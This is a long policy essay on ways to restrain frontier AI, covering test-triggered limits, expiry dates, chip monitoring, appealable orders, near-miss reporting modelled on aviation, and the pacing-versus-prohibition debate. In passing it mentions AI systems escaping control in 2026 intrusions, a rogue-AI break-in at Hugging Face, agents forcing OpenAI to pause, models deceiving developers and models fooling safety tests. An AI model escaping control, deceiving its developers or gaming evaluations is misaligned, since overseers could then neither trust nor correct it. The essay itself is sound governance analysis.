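People who warned about asbestos and lead could point to sick workers. Warnings about extinction from AI depend much more on argument, although the 2026 intrusions provided some physical evidence of systems escaping control. The harm from asbestos and lead also built up over decades, so governments that acted late could still protect most of the people who came afterwards, which would be impossible if an AI system killed everyone.

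## Ways to restrain AI that avoid these failures

Whether a restriction on AI backfires depends heavily on what triggers it, when it ends, whom inspectors watch and who can challenge it. Other fields have worked on these problems for decades, and some of their solutions have begun to appear in AI law.

### Limits that a test result sets off

A ban with a vague definition leaves developers unsure what is prohibited, and a fixed limit on computing power allows increasingly dangerous models as algorithms improve. A capability trigger is meant to avoid both problems. The regulator and developers agree in advance on a list of dangerous abilities and a test for each. Developers run the tests at fixed intervals during training. If a model scores above an agreed mark, its developer cannot continue training until it has added certain safeguards and an outside evaluator has confirmed that they work.

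The threshold for restricting a model has to be below the level considered dangerous, because models can improve between tests. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it can do hacking jobs that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of the jobs models can do doubles every four months. If developers test every six months, a model just under the threshold could do jobs 2.8 times as long by the next test, so the threshold would have to be about 14 hours. With monthly tests it could be almost 34 hours, so the regulator could leave more harmless models alone.

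Some companies already have triggers for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires them as models reach certain thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In May 2025 the company put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But a company can rewrite its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace.

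California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives such promises some legal force. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their thresholds and follow their own published rules, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state doesn't choose the thresholds, and the California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

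This arrangement rewards companies for promising little. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the wording was ambiguous. Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its scaling policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

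Triggers also depend on tests that a model can't fool, and nobody can yet guarantee such tests. Even so, triggers fit what is known about timing better than a fixed date does. In one version of Bostrom's timing model, where tests reveal how risky a system is, the best plan is to launch only once the evidence looks good enough.

### Expiry dates that need a fresh vote

A pause can outlive its purpose if ending it requires a decision that no politician wants to make. If the pause has an expiry date, it ends unless legislators vote to renew it. They may well renew it, as the US Congress repeatedly did with post-2001 surveillance powers. A pause with a 90% chance of renewal each year has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. With a 75% chance of renewal, that falls to about 6%.

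Requiring a bigger majority each time can make renewal less automatic. Under South Africa's 1996 constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months. The first needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and later ones need 60%. In 2004 the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed raising the required majority further, to 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

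Governments can get around expiry dates on emergency powers by using other laws. In March 2020, South Africa's government responded to COVID-19 under an ordinary disaster law rather than declaring a state of emergency. The disaster law let a minister extend the measures month by month without a vote in parliament, and the state of disaster lasted two years. An expiry date on an AI pause would likewise do little if officials could get the same result with export controls.

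If a pause has a fixed end date, developers also know when to have their chips ready. To avoid a sudden leap, the pause could be followed by weaker rules, such as a test before each fourfold increase in training compute. Under the American bill to ban superintelligence, the pause would instead last until a new agency finished writing its rules, so it would stay in force if the agency never finished.

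### Watching only the largest clusters

Governments could enforce a halt without monitoring everyone's computers, as long as dangerous training requires a large data centre. Barnett suggests several steps that would cost fairly little now. Governments could require each new AI chip to securely confirm its location to work. They could limit small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent computing time instead, which would keep the chips in a few big buildings without denying anyone their use. They could also use export controls to keep chip-making machinery out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.

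Inspectors would then need to tell whether a cluster was training a new model or running an old one. The tools for this are still prototypes. If the tools failed or rivals didn't trust them, Barnett's last resort would be for each country to switch off its chips and let the others check. That would be expensive, because it would also stop the useful work existing models do.

Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that leaders would accept similar checks on AI today. He also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, which is a reason to start registering chips before negotiations on a ban begin.

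Inspections like these would miss small hidden clusters, a gap that grows as algorithms improve. Current law barely monitors even large clusters. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ training operations. California uses its threshold of 10²⁶ operations only to decide which companies must file documents.

### Orders that a company can challenge

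The June 2026 export order that took Anthropic's models offline came without a published standard or a hearing. US law allowed this because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules on agency decisions and court review.

A safer procedure would require officials to state in writing the evidence, the rule they are applying and what the company must do to get the order lifted. The company could appeal to a court with a short deadline for ruling, and judges could examine classified evidence in private with security-cleared lawyers. A second institution would also have to agree to the order.

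Requiring a second official to approve an order catches errors but also blocks some good orders. Suppose one official would approve 20% of unjustified orders and reject 10% of justified ones. Two such officials, judging independently, would both approve only 4% of the unjustified orders, but at least one would reject 19% of the justified ones. In an emergency, it makes more sense to let one official act at once and have the order lapse after, say, ten days unless the other confirms it. These percentages no longer hold if both officials answer to the same president, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

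European law comes closest to avoiding these failures. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but it has to give reasons, and the company can challenge the order in the EU's courts. The United States moved towards less openness in 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting models before release. Only the companies that chose to take part would know the details.

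### How pilots learned to report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nothing ensured that the warning reached other airlines.

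The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes a mistake or hazard to NASA.
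2. NASA analysts read the report and may call the person for details. They then remove the name and anything else that could identify the sender.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it. It adds many reports to a public database.
4. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule, it won't fine them or suspend their licence, provided that they reported within ten days and broke the rule by accident. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

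NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives roughly 8,000, for a total of more than two million. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. American flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, cockpit warnings and training also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting.

Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing records showed 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years. NASA can pass on warnings but can't order anyone to move a helicopter route.

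Copying this system for AI would mean giving the reports to a body that neither punishes nor promotes AI companies. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and people could identify the source of an unusual report. The protection would also have to cover companies, except when they had been reckless or had concealed something.

Most importantly, pilots report near misses, while SB 53 mostly requires reports only after someone is hurt. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A model that deceives its developer can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore fell outside the law,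 Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, not only after release.

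OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Existing rules elsewhere would have required earlier notice if they had applied. California allows 15 days, the EU code allows five for serious cybersecurity breaches, and New York allows 72 hours.

### Publishing flaws while guarding the weights

SB 53, California's AI safety law, distinguishes fairly well between keeping a model's weights secret, which protects the public, and keeping its faults secret, which usually protects the company. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers' published frameworks must describe how they protect unreleased weights, and developers must publish a summary of a model's risk assessments before releasing it. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

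The California Legislature's *SB 53* also covers models that companies use only internally. Developers send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and members of the public can report incidents too. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. This makes companies more willing to write candidly, but outsiders can't tell whether the office acts on what it receives.

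Somebody still has to check that the documents are true. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* compared Anthropic's new embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. By December, Mowshowitz was reporting that AI companies had let evaluators in but had not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The White House accord has the same weakness. It calls for an external auditor, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

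### What the current rules add up to

California's law was the first of its kind in the United States, and New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. New York's legislature had voted to ban releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban and came much closer to California's law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the binding AI Act. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web.

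| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers choose their own risk limits | Companies have published frameworks; the state's first summary of incidents is due in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours; a new state oversight office | Developers choose their own risk limits | None yet, because it takes effect in January 2027 |
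| EU code of practice | Risk levels defined by capabilities; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Companies needn't sign, but must still obey the AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed; Meta refused |
| Paris Call | Nothing binding; signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Deadlines and risk limits | The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign |
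| US-China incident channel | The two governments agreed to set it up | What counts as an incident | Agreed in September 2026, with no public threshold |

The European rules are the strongest on paper. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, and California's choices may matter more for now. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect those choices to influence AI rules in the rest of the United States and abroad.

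The US-China incident channel could reduce the chance that either government mistakes a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. The two governments announced it in almost the same words, except that the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The channel would be of little use if a government learned of an incident a month late.

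The five rules in the table are mostly about information. None sets a common limit on what a model may be able to do or provides for a pause. They are therefore unlikely to cause the harms Bostrom fears from a pause, but they also leave the decision to stop with companies, except where the Commission intervenes.

### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett values information and chip tracking mainly because governments may one day want to stop AI development. His paper sorts the developments that could take away that option by how hard they would be to reverse. Companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections are reversible. The spread of chips and society's growing dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, and better algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. He says his recommendations would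 make a halt possible but would not impose one.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also wanted "the option to buy time". This option is attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to keep it open.

But Barnett's cheap measures don't protect against everything on his list. Tracking chips doesn't slow research on algorithms, and reporting a dangerous model doesn't undo its creation. If training keeps getting cheaper, governments may have to use the option early or not at all. In June 2026, Miotti argued in Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* that the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor within a few years, so governments should prohibit it before then.

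### Pacing or prohibition

In his September article, Miotti rejected the slowdown that Amodei and other chief executives had just endorsed, writing that it "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He wants the United States, Britain and their allies to prohibit superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other countries and deter anyone else from building it. They would use their control over the supply of chips to check compliance. Other AI development would continue, and there would be no global regulator.

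His argument is easiest to defend if nobody is learning how to control superintelligence, because slowing down would then only delay the disaster. Amodei's case for pacing assumes the opposite. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the disagreement. Suppose superintelligence built on the present schedule would arrive after two more years of research and have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A ban would remove that risk if it held. If it collapsed, the risk would return to 50%, or rise to 60% if the collapse left less careful developers in the lead.

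| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk after two years of pacing | Ban is safer if its chance of holding is above | Same, if a failed ban raises the risk to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| 1% | 49% | 2% | 18% |

Even a ban that will probably fail is safer than pacing if research achieves almost nothing. The better research works, the more likely a ban must be to hold before it is the safer choice. The table leaves out what people would lose under a ban that held forever, including the cures that Amodei and Bostrom hope for. Pacing could also last longer than two years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI 2027 forecasters want to spread development over perhaps a decade. If research removed 20% of the remaining risk each year, ten years of it would cut the risk from 50% to about 5%.

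*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz points out that this is a good objection to an American pause but a weak one to Miotti's proposal, which would also cover China. He asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

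Amodei's plan also contains something close to a narrow prohibition. His essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing. According to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*, he suggested that agreements with rival countries start with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then move to shared testing, then a speed limit on self-improvement, and only then a general slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because a country can count missiles by satellite but can't see how quickly a rival's AI is improving itself.

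Supporters of prohibition fairly object that pacing lets companies decide when to slow down. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for restraint, and Karpf noted that his worries had not led him to delay the company's stock market flotation. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models only when companies agree to it, according to a commentary published by the defence research institute RUSI. There is some evidence that companies will slow down when frightened. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused part of its frontier work and slowed some training while it checked its safeguards, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. But the company itself decided when the pause began, how much it covered and when it ended.

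Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a critic of prohibition, argues that banning superintelligence until it is proved safe would put it under the control of a group of governments with armies and police. Nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it, he reasons, so the ban would need an approved place to build it, Marketing AI Institute reports. Miotti could avoid this by never planning to lift the ban, but that would be the permanent halt that Bostrom fears.

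*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the wider charge of tyranny. It argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons didn't make them totalitarian. This is persuasive for a ban enforced at a few hundred data centres, but less persuasive for one that involves restricting research and interviewing scientists, which a long halt would probably need.

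### A brake that doesn't stay on

Bostrom's position falls between the two, since he finds a short pause late in development attractive. He suggests that if a leading company stopped by itself and the evidence of danger were strong, a rival might agree to stop too, perhaps after a nudge from the government. OpenAI's slowdown in August resembled this, although the danger came from its own agents and no rival is known to have stopped with it.

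One fear is that the infrastructure for a short pause will make a long one easy. Barnett lends this some support, writing that slowing or steering AI would take largely the same infrastructure as halting it. The chip register, tamper-resistant monitors and trained inspectors would all still be there after a six-month pause, as would the people whose jobs depended on them.

Removing the machinery after each pause would calm that fear but defeat Barnett's purpose, because governments might not have time to rebuild it. As a compromise, governments could permanently keep the incident reports and the chip register, which would show where the large clusters are. Their authority to halt training would lapse after a few months unless a legislature renewed it by a larger majority each time.

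A ban with an expiry date would not satisfy Miotti, because it would encourage developers to wait it out. It also doesn't fully answer Bostrom, because a frightened legislature could quickly repeal the expiry rule. Putting the rule in a treaty would make it harder to repeal, but the treaty would also need protection against governments withdrawing from it.
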